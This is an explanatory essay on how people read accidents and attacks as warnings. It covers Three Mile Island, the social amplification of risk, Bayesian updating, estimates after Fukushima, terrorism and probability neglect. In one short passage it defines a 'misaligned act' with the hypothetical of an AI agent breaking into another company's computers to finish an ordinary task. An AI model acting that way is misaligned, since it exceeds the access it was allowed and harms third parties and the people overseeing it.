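# The signal value of accidents and attacks, and how the public may read AI incidents

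## What it means for an accident or attack to be a signal

The signal value of an accident or attack is the extent to which people take it as new information that similar or worse events are likely. The term comes from the study of risk perception, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers. It helps explain why some events that do little direct harm have very large consequences, while others that kill many people have few. The standard illustration is the accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

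### Three Mile Island

The accident began with routine maintenance on a water purification system, which tripped the pumps that fed the steam generators of the station's second reactor. The emergency supply could not take over because someone had left two valves shut. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and the upper half of the core boiled dry.

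The accident at Three Mile Island killed and injured no one. According to EPRI Journal's *Nuclear Safety After TMI* (1980), the most exposed person outside the plant probably received less than 40 millirem, about as much as five months of natural background radiation. On cautious assumptions, the article gives an even chance of one extra cancer case in twenty years among the area's 2.3 million people, where about 300,000 cases would occur anyway. It put the expected cost of cleanup and repair at more than $400 million, and replacement electricity added nearly $1 million a day.

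The costs elsewhere were much larger. The federal regulator suspended licensing and drew up new requirements for every reactor in the country. A first batch of 23 changes would cost about $1 billion. A second batch of more than 180 might cost $3.5 billion in modifications and up to $32 billion in replacement power while plants stood idle. Utilities cancelled 16 nuclear projects in little more than a year. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, also list reduced operation of reactors worldwide and stronger opposition to nuclear power. They suspect that the accident made people warier of chemical plants and genetic engineering too.

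The largest figure in circulation is $500 billion, which Paul Slovic, the psychologist most closely associated with the idea of signal value, cited in papers of 1984 and 1987. It comes from the same issue of EPRI Journal, the magazine of a research institute that the electric utilities had founded. The institute assumed that the country had lost nuclear capacity worth 2 million barrels of oil a day until the end of the century, however much energy people saved. It then priced the oil, about 15 billion barrels, at some $33 a barrel, although another calculation on the same page implies a price of $21. The article's tally of 16 cancelled and 30 postponed plants comes to only 1.25 million barrels a day. The article also attributes the whole loss to fear of the accident, although a page earlier it lists slower growth in demand and difficulty in raising capital as contributing causes. The utilities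 had an interest in making the cost of regulation look large, and each of these choices raises the figure.

Reactor orders give a further reason to doubt that the Three Mile Island accident was the main cause of the decline in American reactor building. About 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (2011), by the energy analysts Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman. The last new order was placed in 1978. Growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7% a year to about 3%, which left utilities with far more capacity than they needed, and interest rates climbed to around 20% just as the new safety rules arrived. Reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident delayed reactors already under construction and made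 them more expensive, but they think the other causes together did more to end new orders. They repeat the case in *Three Mile Island* (2013). Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet, and they estimate that using nuclear power in place of fossil fuels could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. Their estimate assumes that the fleet would otherwise have kept expanding, which is hard to reconcile with how few reactors were on order before the accident.

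The example works even without the $500 billion. The two batches of modifications cost $4.5 billion, about eleven times the bill for cleanup and repair. That is again an industry projection, though *Three Mile Island-2* (1982), a symposium paper on the commercial effects, also puts the necessary changes at around $50 million for each nuclear plant. Some of this money improved safety, for example by paying for instruments that show whether a relief valve is open, so not all of it was overreaction. The costs also arose without a public revolt. EPRI Journal reports that a year after the accident, most people in national and Pennsylvanian polls still supported nuclear power. Much of the expense came through regulators who wanted changes and utility boards that could not tell what the regulators would want next.

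### Signal value

Slovic's explanation is that people took the accident as a warning. In 1984 he, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to rate how far each of a set of mishaps served as a warning to society, by giving new information about the probability of similar or even more destructive mishaps in the same activity. The 1984 and 1987 papers also call this property "informativeness" and "signal potential". *The Psychology of Risk* (Slovic, 2009), a set of lecture slides, uses almost the same wording and lists the gas leak at Bhopal, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as high-signal events.

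Under this definition, the information has to be new, so a disaster of a kind that everyone already expects has little signal value even if it kills many people. The definition also concerns what people perceive, so the public may be alarmed by an event from which engineers learn nothing new, or overlook one from which they learn a great deal.

Kasperson and colleagues contrast a train wreck with a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory. The wreck may kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because railways are familiar and people think they understand how trains crash. The small accident can cause great concern if people interpret it to mean that nobody properly understands or controls the hazard. It then raises their estimate of future accidents, some of them perhaps much worse, whereas the wreck leaves their estimate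 of future wrecks about the same.

Sources differ on how much signal value explains. Kasperson and colleagues write that what an event portends determines its seriousness and wider impact "in part". In his slides, Slovic states without that qualification that signal value determines the perceived seriousness of a mishap, its media coverage and its long-range costs. The weaker claim is safer, because the nuclear industry had many other problems in 1979.

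Whether people read an event as a warning depends partly on how they already see the hazard behind it. Psychologists have asked people to rate hazards on scales such as old to new or controllable to uncontrollable, and the ratings fall into two main groups.

Dread risk describes how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed a hazard seems. People who rate a hazard high on one of these traits tend to rate it high on the others.

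A hazard ranks high on unknown risk when it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. A typical example is a chemical that might cause cancer decades after exposure. Signal value tends to rise with both dread and unknown risk. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, expects the widest consequences from events that people dread, understand poorly, or both.

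### The social amplification of risk

Signal value is one mechanism within a larger theory. Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk in 1988 to explain why risks that experts rate as minor can have heavy social and economic costs. They took the image from communications theory, where a transmitter receives a message, strengthens some parts of it, weakens or drops others, and sends a changed message on. (Critics dispute the word "amplification", which suggests a true level of risk that society then distorts.)

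The process begins with an event, such as an accident, a leak, a report of exposure or the discovery of pollution. Somebody then describes the event in a message. The message may contain a fact (a certain amount of gas escaped), an inference (the gas endangers health) and a judgement against some standard (the amount is over the legal limit). It may also include a symbol, such as the mushroom cloud that many people associate with nuclear energy.

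The message then passes through what the theory calls amplification stations. These are the people and organizations that handle information about a risk, who include scientists, the agencies in charge, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. Each station filters what it receives and adds its own values and conclusions. Filtering can start with the scientists. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide in 1984, the public was already worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes. It did this although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source of exposure. As a result, journalists and politicians heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

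Heavy coverage can strengthen a message whatever its content, because repeated stories keep attention on one risk and away from others. Open disagreement among experts and dramatic reports have a similar effect. During the Three Mile Island accident, the public heard that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days and blow the top off. Kasperson and colleagues doubt that reassuring statements can undo the effect of such a report.

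Signal value belongs to the next stage, interpretation. The theory places it beside three other mechanisms: the mental short cuts and values that people apply to any risk, the influence of groups that have taken sides, and stigma, meaning a lasting bad image that leads people to avoid a place or product. None of the 1988 examples of events with high signal value is a deadly accident. If officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are hiding something. If scientists quarrel over a health study, people may conclude that the experts do not understand the hazard. If a regulator announces that a contaminant in the water carries a very low risk compared with other risks, people may conclude that the managers do not care who gets hurt.

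People then act on their interpretation. They stop buying a product, protest, sue or press for new rules. Ripple effects are the harms this behaviour causes beyond the direct harm. They reach the victims and the responsible company first, then perhaps the rest of the industry, and in extreme cases unrelated technologies and institutions. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide sales of the cheese from all makers, including French rivals, fell by more than a quarter. People react to the ripple effects as well, so the process can repeat, and it can change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

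The paper presented this only as a framework for research. It left open whether such a theory would ever predict which events set off ripples, and its examples were chosen to fit. The figure for the cheese comes from a newspaper story.

The same stations can also play a risk down, which the theory calls attenuation. Radon in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt were all well-documented causes of death, but they aroused little public interest at the time. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody could attend to every risk they meet in a day, but it can also leave a serious danger without a response. EPRI Journal recounts an example from the history of Three Mile Island. Before the accident there, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974 and at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and instruments had falsely indicated that the system was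 full of water. Both times the operators noticed early and prevented any damage. Few people in the industry grasped what the incidents meant, so these very informative warnings had almost no signal value.

### Accidents and attacks

The 1988 framework barely covers deliberate harm. It treats sabotage and terrorism mainly as possible results of public alarm, for instance when a disgruntled worker imitates an accident, rather than as events that start the process. The messages it describes are mostly about competence and honesty. They suggest one reading of a harmful event, that the technology is not under control because the people in charge do not understand it or do not manage it properly.

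People may read an attack differently, as evidence that someone hostile is willing and able to carry it out. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Slovic and Weber, in a 2002 review of research on extreme events, distinguished terrorism from technological failure and human error because it involves "an intelligent and motivated opponent". Failures and errors can be predicted in terms of probability, but an opponent makes choices, so Slovic and Weber assign terrorism to game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In *Terrorism as hazard* (2002), Slovic considers models of terrorists' minds too crude to predict where, when or how the next attack will come. William Burns, in Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), notes that terrorists stage attacks to win media attention, and argues that the vivid images make people overreact to very small probabilities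 of future harm. Unlike an accident, such an attack is a signal in the ordinary sense of the word, because it has a sender who wants people to be afraid.

An event can be read as a sign of a flawed system or of a hostile person, and the two readings give people different things to worry about. Suppose chlorine leaks from a factory. If a worn valve caused the leak, people have reason to worry about other factories with the same valve and about whoever inspects them. If someone opened the valve on purpose, people have reason to worry about that person and any associates, who may next attack a target that has nothing to do with chlorine. Many real events support both readings, as when an attacker succeeds because the guards were careless. It is also not obvious which reading should cause more alarm, since an attacker may try again but can be arrested, while a design fault may go unnoticed in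 many other plants.

An accident is harm that nobody intended, while an attack is harm that a person or group intended. Describing AI incidents requires two more terms. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as writing software that steals passwords. It amounts to an attack with the system as the tool. A misaligned act is harmful or forbidden behaviour that an AI system chooses in pursuit of a task or goal, though neither its developer nor its user wanted it. For example, an AI agent might break into another company's computers to finish an ordinary assignment. This resembles an accident because no person intended the harm, but it is closer to an attack in that the system chose the action and might choose it again.

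## Theory: how much one event should change an estimate of risk

Signal value concerns how far people actually revise their expectations after an event. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how far they should revise them, once they spell out what they believed beforehand. The formula does not include the number of deaths, so an accident that hurts nobody can justify a much larger revision than a disaster that kills hundreds.

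### Accidents as entries in a record

Suppose a certain kind of accident happens at a constant average rate that nobody knows exactly, and one accident does not change the chance of another. The number of accidents in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution. Statisticians often describe a person's uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The person's belief is as firm as if they had already seen *a* accidents in *b* years, so their best estimate of the yearly rate is *a*/*b*. If *y* more accidents happen in the next *E* years, the new estimate is (*a* + *y*)/(*b* + *E*).

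An old technology such as the railway has a long record. Suppose people have counted 100 accidents on twenty lines over fifty years, or 1,000 line-years of operation. They expect 0.1 accidents a year on each line. One more accident in one more line-year raises that estimate to 101/1,001, or about 0.101, an increase of about 1%.

A new technology has hardly any track record. Engineers may expect one accident in a thousand years but be so unsure that their estimate should count only as much as a record of half an accident in 500 years. If an accident happens in the following year, the estimate rises to 1.5/501, or about 0.003 accidents a year, three times the original estimate.

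The two results differ because of a, the number of accidents behind the estimate. One new accident raises the estimate by a proportion of roughly 1/a, which is 1% for the railway and 200% for the new technology. The number of years makes almost no difference to this proportion. It does affect the final estimate, which is still higher for the railway, at one accident every ten years, than for the new technology, at one every 334. Someone can therefore sharply raise their estimate of a technology's risk and still think it fairly safe.

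A year without an accident is also evidence, but it lowers the risk estimate for the new technology by only 0.2%. A person who reasons perfectly will therefore grow slowly less worried over many quiet years and then much more worried on the day of an accident, which an observer could easily mistake for panic.

### Accidents as evidence about management

People rarely treat an accident as just one more in a count. They ask what it shows about the people in charge, and answering that requires comparing two hypotheses, that the technology is badly managed and that it is not. Suppose an accident happens with a technology that was thought to have a 5% chance of being badly managed. The chance of an accident in any year is 20% if it is badly managed and 1% if it is not.

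The answer is easiest to see by counting cases. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, reports that doctors, students and members of the public make far fewer mistakes with Bayes' rule when a problem is given as counts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such technologies, 50 have bad managers, and 20% of those, or ten, have an accident within the year. The other 950 have good managers, and 1% of those, or 9.5, also have one. Ten of the 19.5 technologies with accidents are badly managed, so a single accident raises the probability of bad management from 5% to about 51%.

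The accident also raises the forecast. Before it, the chance of an accident in the coming year was just under 2% (5% of 20% plus 95% of 1%). Afterwards, the same sum with the new weights gives about 10.7%.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that bad managers have twenty times as many accidents as good ones. If they had only twice as many, the suspicion would rise from 5% to less than 10%. The starting belief also matters, since even with the ratio of twenty, a person who began with a suspicion of 1% would end at 17%. An accident that good and bad managers are equally likely to suffer, such as a meteorite strike, should not change anyone's opinion of the management.

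Trust returns slowly in this model. A quiet year is slightly more likely under good management than under bad, so each one lowers the probability that management is bad by a little. It takes about fourteen quiet years in a row to bring that probability back to 5%.

By the same calculation, an accident in one place can be a reason for alarm in another. If the same company runs ten plants, or the same inspectors approve them, a failure at one is evidence about all ten. The failure is mostly evidence about the plant where it happened if each plant has its own managers and design.

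### The estimates before and after Fukushima

The economists Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) made this kind of calculation for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactor cores melted after an earthquake and a tsunami cut off the power on 11 March 2011. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, they used four statistical models to estimate the rate of meltdowns with and without the new accident. Their data covered some 14,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and ten accidents since 1959 in which a reactor core at least partly melted, with Fukushima counted as one.

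| Model | Meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, accident record only | 62 | 67 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, record combined with an earlier safety study | 41 | 44 | up 8% |
| Rate that changes steadily over time | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 times as high |
| Recent years count for more than distant ones | 4.4 | 195 | 44 times as high |

The second model is the gamma-Poisson calculation described above. Its starting belief comes from an American safety study of 1990, which the economists treat as equivalent to one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. As with the railway, a tenth meltdown raises the estimate only slightly because nine were already on the list. For a newspaper reader who had heard only of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the same calculation would start from two accidents, and one more would raise the estimate by nearly half.

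Both constant-rate models assume that reactors were as dangerous in 2010 as in 1960, although most of the meltdowns came early, when there were few reactors. The third model allows the rate to change, and its estimated rate falls by about 11% a year. A meltdown in 2011 was therefore very surprising under this model, and it more than triples the estimated risk.

The fourth model goes further by multiplying the weight of all past experience by 0.814 every year. By 2011, this discount reduces the nine earlier meltdowns on the list to the equivalent of about one-fiftieth of an accident, so one new event was bound to change the estimate greatly. The final figure is hard to believe as a forecast because it implies about 0.85 meltdowns a year across the world's 433 reactors, when there had been ten in more than half a century. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect, which its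 abstract gives as a factor of ten. The threefold rise is easier to defend, although it assumes that accidents in different years are independent, and the paper's own test rejects that assumption.

The size of the change also depends on which events are counted. In his 2013 paper, Lévêque counts the three Fukushima reactors separately and leaves out a research reactor, which gives eleven meltdowns, eight of them before Fukushima. On that count, the constant-rate estimate rises by about a third instead of 8%.

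Lévêque also shows how to combine the accident record with what engineers know. Engineers estimate risk by tracing every sequence of failures they can think of and multiplying the probabilities in each. For American reactors in the 1990s, this gave 6.5 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, while the world's record gave 78. Lévêque gives the engineers' figure the weight of 25,000 reactor-years and the record its actual 14,000, and arrives at 32 per 100,000. For Europe's 143 reactors, that is about a 4.5% chance of a meltdown each year. Lévêque puts it at 4.4 in 1,000, which misplaces a decimal point. In his view, opponents of nuclear power who look only at past accidents give the engineers' knowledge no weight, while stubborn defenders give it so much that no accident could change their minds.

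Starting estimates of risk differ widely. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares two kinds of published estimate for a world with 400 reactors. Estimates based on past events give one major accident every 25 years, and engineers' safety assessments give one every 2,500 years.

None of these models uses the details of what went wrong at Fukushima, which are arguably the most informative part. By the 1980s researchers had found evidence of earlier waves higher than ten metres in the area, but the plant's operator ignored it, and so did a regulator that had grown too close to the industry. Lévêque adds that the official estimate of the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the site was less than 2 in 100,000 a year, whereas historians had identified six on that coast since 869, or about 5 in 1,000 a year. Escobar Rangel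 and Lévêque think it likely that other plants stand in hazardous places under weak regulators. Someone who agrees has reason to revise their estimate of risk by much more than 8%, because they can treat the accident as evidence about management as well as adding it to the count as the tenth accident.

### Attacks and the motivated opponent

Attackers make plans and change them in response to what others do, unlike a worn valve or the floods, earthquakes and storms that Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, call "games against nature". Estimating the danger of attacks therefore requires considering how many people want to carry them out, how likely each is to succeed, and how they will respond to whatever happens next.

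Suppose there are eight hostile groups, each with a 5% chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. The expected number of attacks is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 a year, or two every five years. If one group attacks and the police arrest all its members, seven groups remain and the expected number falls to 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 a year. If better protection then halves each remaining group's chance of success, the expected number falls to 7 × 0.025 = 0.175 a year.

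In this example the arrest removes only an eighth of the danger, because the attackers were one group among many. If one person with no allies had posed the whole threat, an arrest would have ended it. How worried people should be after an attack therefore depends heavily on whether they think the attacker was alone, a consideration that doesn't arise when a worn valve causes an accident.

The arithmetic assumes that nobody replaces the arrested group and that the other seven carry on as before. Imitation breaks the first assumption. If reports of the attack inspire two new groups, there will be nine groups, and the expected number of attacks will be 0.45 a year, more than before the attack.

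Attackers can adapt, which violates the second assumption. After the new protection goes up, the seven groups may turn to an unprotected target where each has a 4% chance. The expected number would then be 0.28, and the protection would have lost more than half its benefit. The groups may also learn from the news which methods work. The arrests could instead frighten some of them into giving up. After an accident, the people who learn are mainly engineers. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque attribute part of the long decline in the frequency of meltdowns to changes made after earlier ones.

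Adaptation also makes quiet periods harder to interpret. In the accident models, each year without an accident slightly lowers the estimated risk, but a year without an attack may mean either that the groups have given up or that they are preparing a larger one. William Burns, writing for Cato Unbound, observes that terrorism has no natural point for sounding the "all clear", so alarm lasts longer than after other disasters.

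An attack can also carry the same message as an accident, when it succeeds because a safeguard was weak. Say people think there is a 10% chance that the safeguards are poor, in which case each of the eight groups would succeed with a probability of 20%. Otherwise each would succeed with a probability of about 3.3%. These figures average out at the 5% used above. A successful attack is six times as likely if the safeguards are poor, so the odds that they are poor go from 1 to 9 up to 6 to 9, or 40%. The average chance of success doubles to 10%. Even with one group in prison, the expected number of attacks is now 7 × 0.10 = 0.7 a year, well above the original 0.4. (This leaves out the groups that did not succeed, whose failures count in the safeguards' favour and would make the rise smaller.)

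Whether an attack is a better or worse sign of future risk than an accident therefore depends on the attacker and the defences. A lone attacker who got past sound defences and is now in prison gives people little reason to expect another attack. If the attacker was one of many and got through weak defences, people have reason to expect another attack both because other attackers remain and because the defences are weak. The second reason would remain even if the whole group were in prison. Slovic and Weber think that people see terrorism as so catastrophic and so poorly understood that an incident anywhere may look like an omen of disaster everywhere. By this reasoning, that reaction is justified only in places that share the attacked place's enemies or its weak defences.

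### Whether there is a true risk to amplify

These calculations bear on the complaint that the word "amplification" implies a true level of risk. *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, traces the complaint to two commentaries published alongside the theory in 1988. The sociologist Arie Rip asked how anyone could know whether society was amplifying a particular risk. Steve Rayner objected that the theory mixed its metaphors, using electronic signals in one place and ripples on a pond in another.

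The post points out that a researcher can count how often people on Twitter mention the Zika virus, but no scale shows how many mentions would be too many. The theory is also unclear about whether amplification draws more attention to a risk or makes the risk itself greater. If it makes the risk greater, attenuation should make it smaller, yet a danger may do more harm because everyone overlooks it. The post gives the example of Grenfell Tower, the London block of flats that burned in 2017. A further, political objection is that calling a public worry "amplified" implies that officials may discount it, which favours the institutions whose experts set the baseline.

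Kasperson and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They wrote that there is no such thing as a "true" risk and a socially "distorted" one, because the way people respond to a hazard helps to determine how great the risk is. They even described amplification as a way for society to correct for the indirect costs that technical studies leave out. But in practice they used the experts' assessment as the baseline. The same paper refers to mental short cuts that cause "distortions and errors", to the underestimation of dangers such as radon, and to minor risks "as assessed by technical experts".

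Slovic and Weber give a better argument for the denial. They write that dangers are real but that any measure of risk involves choices. An analyst can express the danger of a chemical plant as deaths per million people, deaths per ton of product or years of life lost, and these measures can rank the same plants differently. Counting years of life lost gives a child's death more weight than an old person's, while counting deaths weighs them equally, and both are value judgements. The Fukushima estimates support the argument, since a single list of accidents produced revisions ranging from 8% to forty-four times.

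A reaction can still be mistaken. Reactors melt down at some frequency, even if nobody knows it precisely, and some estimates of it are worse than others. Bayes' rule also allows a more modest test, which does not require knowing the true frequency. It checks whether a person's change of mind follows from what they believed before and how likely they thought the event was under each explanation. Someone who thinks bad managers have twice as many accidents as good ones, and who after one accident goes from 5% to 50% sure that the managers are bad, has made a mistake by their own assumptions. A person with absurd starting beliefs can pass this test, but it can still separate an excessive reaction from one that merely differs from the experts'.

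### Probability neglect

A more damaging objection is that people may not be estimating probabilities at all. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotion makes people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He distinguishes this from the better-known tendency to think an event likely because examples come easily to mind. That tendency produces a wrong estimate of the probability, whereas neglect means that even a correct estimate hardly affects what people do. If Sunstein is right, people may react strongly to an accident because it gives them a vivid picture of disaster rather than because they have learned anything from it.

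His best evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. When the risk was losing $20, the typical answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, much as theory predicts. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents.

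Sunstein's own experiment provides weaker evidence. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the disease. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, the average rose from $133 to $241, a smaller proportional increase, as he had predicted. But the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and even with the plain description, the average payment rose less than threefold.

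Other studies that Sunstein cites suggest that small probabilities confuse people whether or not they are afraid. In one, people were willing to pay the same premium, on average, to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. In another, people treated very small risks as zero and paid little or nothing for cover, but once a risk passed a certain level they paid far more than the cover was worth. Such a threshold could explain how a modest signal sets off a large response, because an accident that raises the estimated risk by only a few per cent may move a hazard from "safe" to "unsafe" in people's minds.

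In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) remarks that terrorists seem to understand this effect and use it to create more fear than the likely harm would warrant. In one study he cites, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against every cause of loss. Learning from events could not make these offers consistent, because the second policy includes the first.

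Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) reply in *Fear of Democracy* that regulating a risk also means endorsing one contested cultural vision over others, which expert cost-benefit analysis conceals. This may well describe political fights over nuclear power, but it does not explain why anyone would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. Slovic and Weber defend fear as an early warning system that prompts people to act. They also point out that people give rare events too much weight when they read a description of the odds, but tend to give them too little when they learn from experience, in which the event has usually not happened yet.

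Sunstein himself gives the most important reply. His evidence comes from cases where the experimenter states the probability, so ignoring it is plainly a mistake. He concedes that when nobody can estimate the probability of a danger, it may be sensible to focus on the worst case. People are in this position after the first serious accident with a new technology.

Neglect and learning probably both occur, and Burns accepts both, but they predict different reactions to later news. People who have revised their estimate of the risk should calm down when they hear that the fault existed in only one plant, or that the attacker had no allies and is in prison, while people who are responding only to the image of disaster should stay just as frightened.

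## Rating studies: which accidents people take as warnings

Bayes' rule has no term for the number of deaths, but in the early 1980s many risk analysts estimated an accident's impact on society almost entirely from that number. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued against this practice in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), using an experiment on large and small accidents and two studies of signal value.

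### Deaths as a measure of social cost

The models they criticized treat the social cost of an accident as proportional to *N*^α, where *N* is the number of people it kills. If α is 1, each death counts the same however many people die in the accident. If α is 2, one accident that kills 100 people has a social cost of 100², or 10,000 units, while a hundred accidents that kill one person each have a combined social cost of 100 units. If α is 0.5, the large accident has a social cost of 10 units, and the hundred small ones still total 100.

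Analysts commonly assumed an α above 1 because they thought one disaster hurts society more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. A regulator who accepts this should pay extra to prevent rare catastrophes, even when the money would save more lives elsewhere. The assumption favours technologies that kill a few people at a time, such as cars, over technologies such as nuclear power.

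Slovic and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were regulators choosing between two safety rules, one that would save more lives on average and one that would prevent a large accident. More than 70% chose the rule that saved more lives. What this implies about α depends on how many deaths each rule would prevent. Suppose one rule prevents 120 separate deaths and the other prevents a single accident that kills 100. Someone who follows the formula will choose the first rule only if 100 to the power α is less than 120, which requires an α below about 1.04. Choosing the first rule is therefore compatible with giving large accidents slightly more weight, but not much more.

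Support for preventing the large accident rose from under 30% to about 43% when its death toll was uncertain, though a majority still preferred the other rule. It seems likelier that some people disliked not knowing how bad the accident could get than that they were following the formula. The formula can produce such a rise, but in the example only people with an α between about 1.03 and 1.04 would change their choice. If the accident is equally likely to kill nobody or 200 people, the average is still 100 deaths, but with an α of 2 the expected cost doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. Anyone with an α of 2, however, would have wanted to prevent the large accident even with a known death toll.

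Slovic and colleagues concluded that no formula based on deaths alone can represent an accident's impact on society. They wanted analysts to trace a particular accident's likely consequences, which depend partly on what people take the accident to mean.

### Ten invented accidents

To compare the effect of deaths with that of information, the researchers made up ten accidents and asked 21 women to rate them. Five were isolated events with familiar causes, such as a bus skidding on ice, a great flood or a meteorite hitting a stadium. The other five suggested a new problem. They included a steering failure in a new model of car, a mysterious illness among workers in a recombinant DNA laboratory, and a partial meltdown of a reactor core in which the radiation stayed inside the plant.

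The women rated how informative each accident was about the danger of the activity. They also rated several kinds of seriousness, including the suffering it would cause, how worried they would feel over the next few days and how much effort should go into preventing another. Their ratings of suffering followed the number of deaths, while their ratings of worry and of the need for prevention mostly followed how informative the accident was. The women found the reactor accident, which killed one person, more worrying than the meteorite, which killed 4,000.

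This answer is sensible by the previous section's reasoning, since a partial meltdown, unlike a meteorite strike, is evidence about the people in charge.

The informative accidents generally killed fewer people than the others, so their death tolls cannot explain the greater worry. A general dislike of human failure may explain some of it, because all five informative accidents involved something that people had made or managed, whereas the flood and the meteorite were natural. Some comparisons are less affected by this problem. For example, the bus accident and the faulty steering accident both involve road vehicles, but only the steering fault is likely to exist in thousands of other cars.

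Twenty-one people are too few to represent any public, and the worry they predicted after reading one sentence may differ from what they would feel after a real accident. The results support the claim that information can matter more than deaths. But none of the ten events was an attack, so the results cannot show whether people learn the same things from deliberate harm.

### Thirty hazards

In a larger study, 78 students judged how strongly an accident with each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning to society. Slovic and colleagues compared the average judgements, or signal value, with each hazard's position on the two groups of perceived traits, dread risk and unknown risk. Signal value had a correlation of .58 with dread risk, .71 with unknown risk, and .92 with the two combined. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.)

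The last figure sounds like a further discovery, but it follows from the other two. The usual form of the analysis makes the two factors uncorrelated with each other. In that case the square of the combined correlation is simply the sum of the separate squares:

.58² + .71² = .336 + .504 = .840, and the square root of .840 is .92.

Based on the squared correlations, unknown risk accounts for about half of the differences in signal value between hazards, and dread for about a third. This ordering is uncertain because it comes from only 30 hazards. If they were a random sample from a larger set, the correlation with signal value could plausibly be anywhere from about .28 to .78 for dread and from about .47 to .85 for unknown risk, so the two could easily be equal.

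It makes sense that unknown risk plays an important part, because one accident changes an estimate most when there is little earlier record. It is less obvious why dread should matter. People may read "even more destructive mishaps" in the question and think first of hazards that could kill thousands. Or dread may raise every rating of how alarming a hazard is, whatever the question.

That second possibility also affects the study's highest figure, a correlation of .94 between an accident's signal value and its seriousness. The students may have treated the two questions as one, in which case the correlation would not show that people judge an accident almost entirely by what it portends. Even averaged ratings contain some error, so two scales that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at .95 if each were 95% reliable. A correlation of .94 would then leave almost no room for any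 difference between seriousness and signal value.

The ratings of the ten accidents are somewhat reassuring, because the 21 women distinguished suffering from worry. People can evidently tell kinds of seriousness apart when the questions are specific. Their answers are therefore better evidence for the importance of signal value than the .94, even though the sample was much smaller.

### Railway accidents and car defects

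Broad labels such as "railways" or "nuclear power" may hide large differences between accidents. Kraus and Slovic (1988), in *Taxonomic Analysis of Perceived Risk*, tested this with 49 railway accident scenarios that varied the type of train, its cargo, and the place and cause of the accident. People saw some of these scenarios as nearly as serious as nuclear reactors. Slovic reported in 1987 that people took accidents involving trains carrying hazardous chemicals as the strongest warnings.

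This qualifies the standard contrast between a train wreck and a small reactor accident, because some train wrecks are unfamiliar. A derailment that releases a chemical cloud in a tunnel makes people wonder what else travels on the line and whether anyone has planned for it. Signal value depends on the particular event, so a technology's average rating is at best a rough guide to how people will react to its next accident.

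When Kraus and Slovic looked at railways alone, the structure of the ratings resembled the two-factor structure found for diverse hazards in some important ways and differed from it in others. Individuals also varied in which traits mattered most to them, but Kraus and Slovic did not think this variation was large enough to overturn the earlier results.

Ratings of car defects departed more clearly from the scales of dread and unknown risk. In *Perception of Risk from Automobile Safety Defects*, Slovic, MacGregor and Kraus (1987) asked people to rate 40 faults of the kind that force recalls. The ratings reduced to two scales. One measured how uncontrollable the damage might be, which resembles part of dread. The other measured whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the fault, which has no close counterpart in unknown risk. In the same paper, Slovic singled out a fuel tank that could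 rupture in a rear-end collision, much like the fault that made the Ford Pinto notorious.

Whether a fault was foreseeable helps buyers tell good management from bad. A fault the company could not have known about is mostly evidence about one part of one car, but if the company knew or should have known, buyers have reason to suspect its other decisions too. The ratings fit this account, because a defect's position on the two scales was closely associated with whether people expected to buy from the same manufacturer again.

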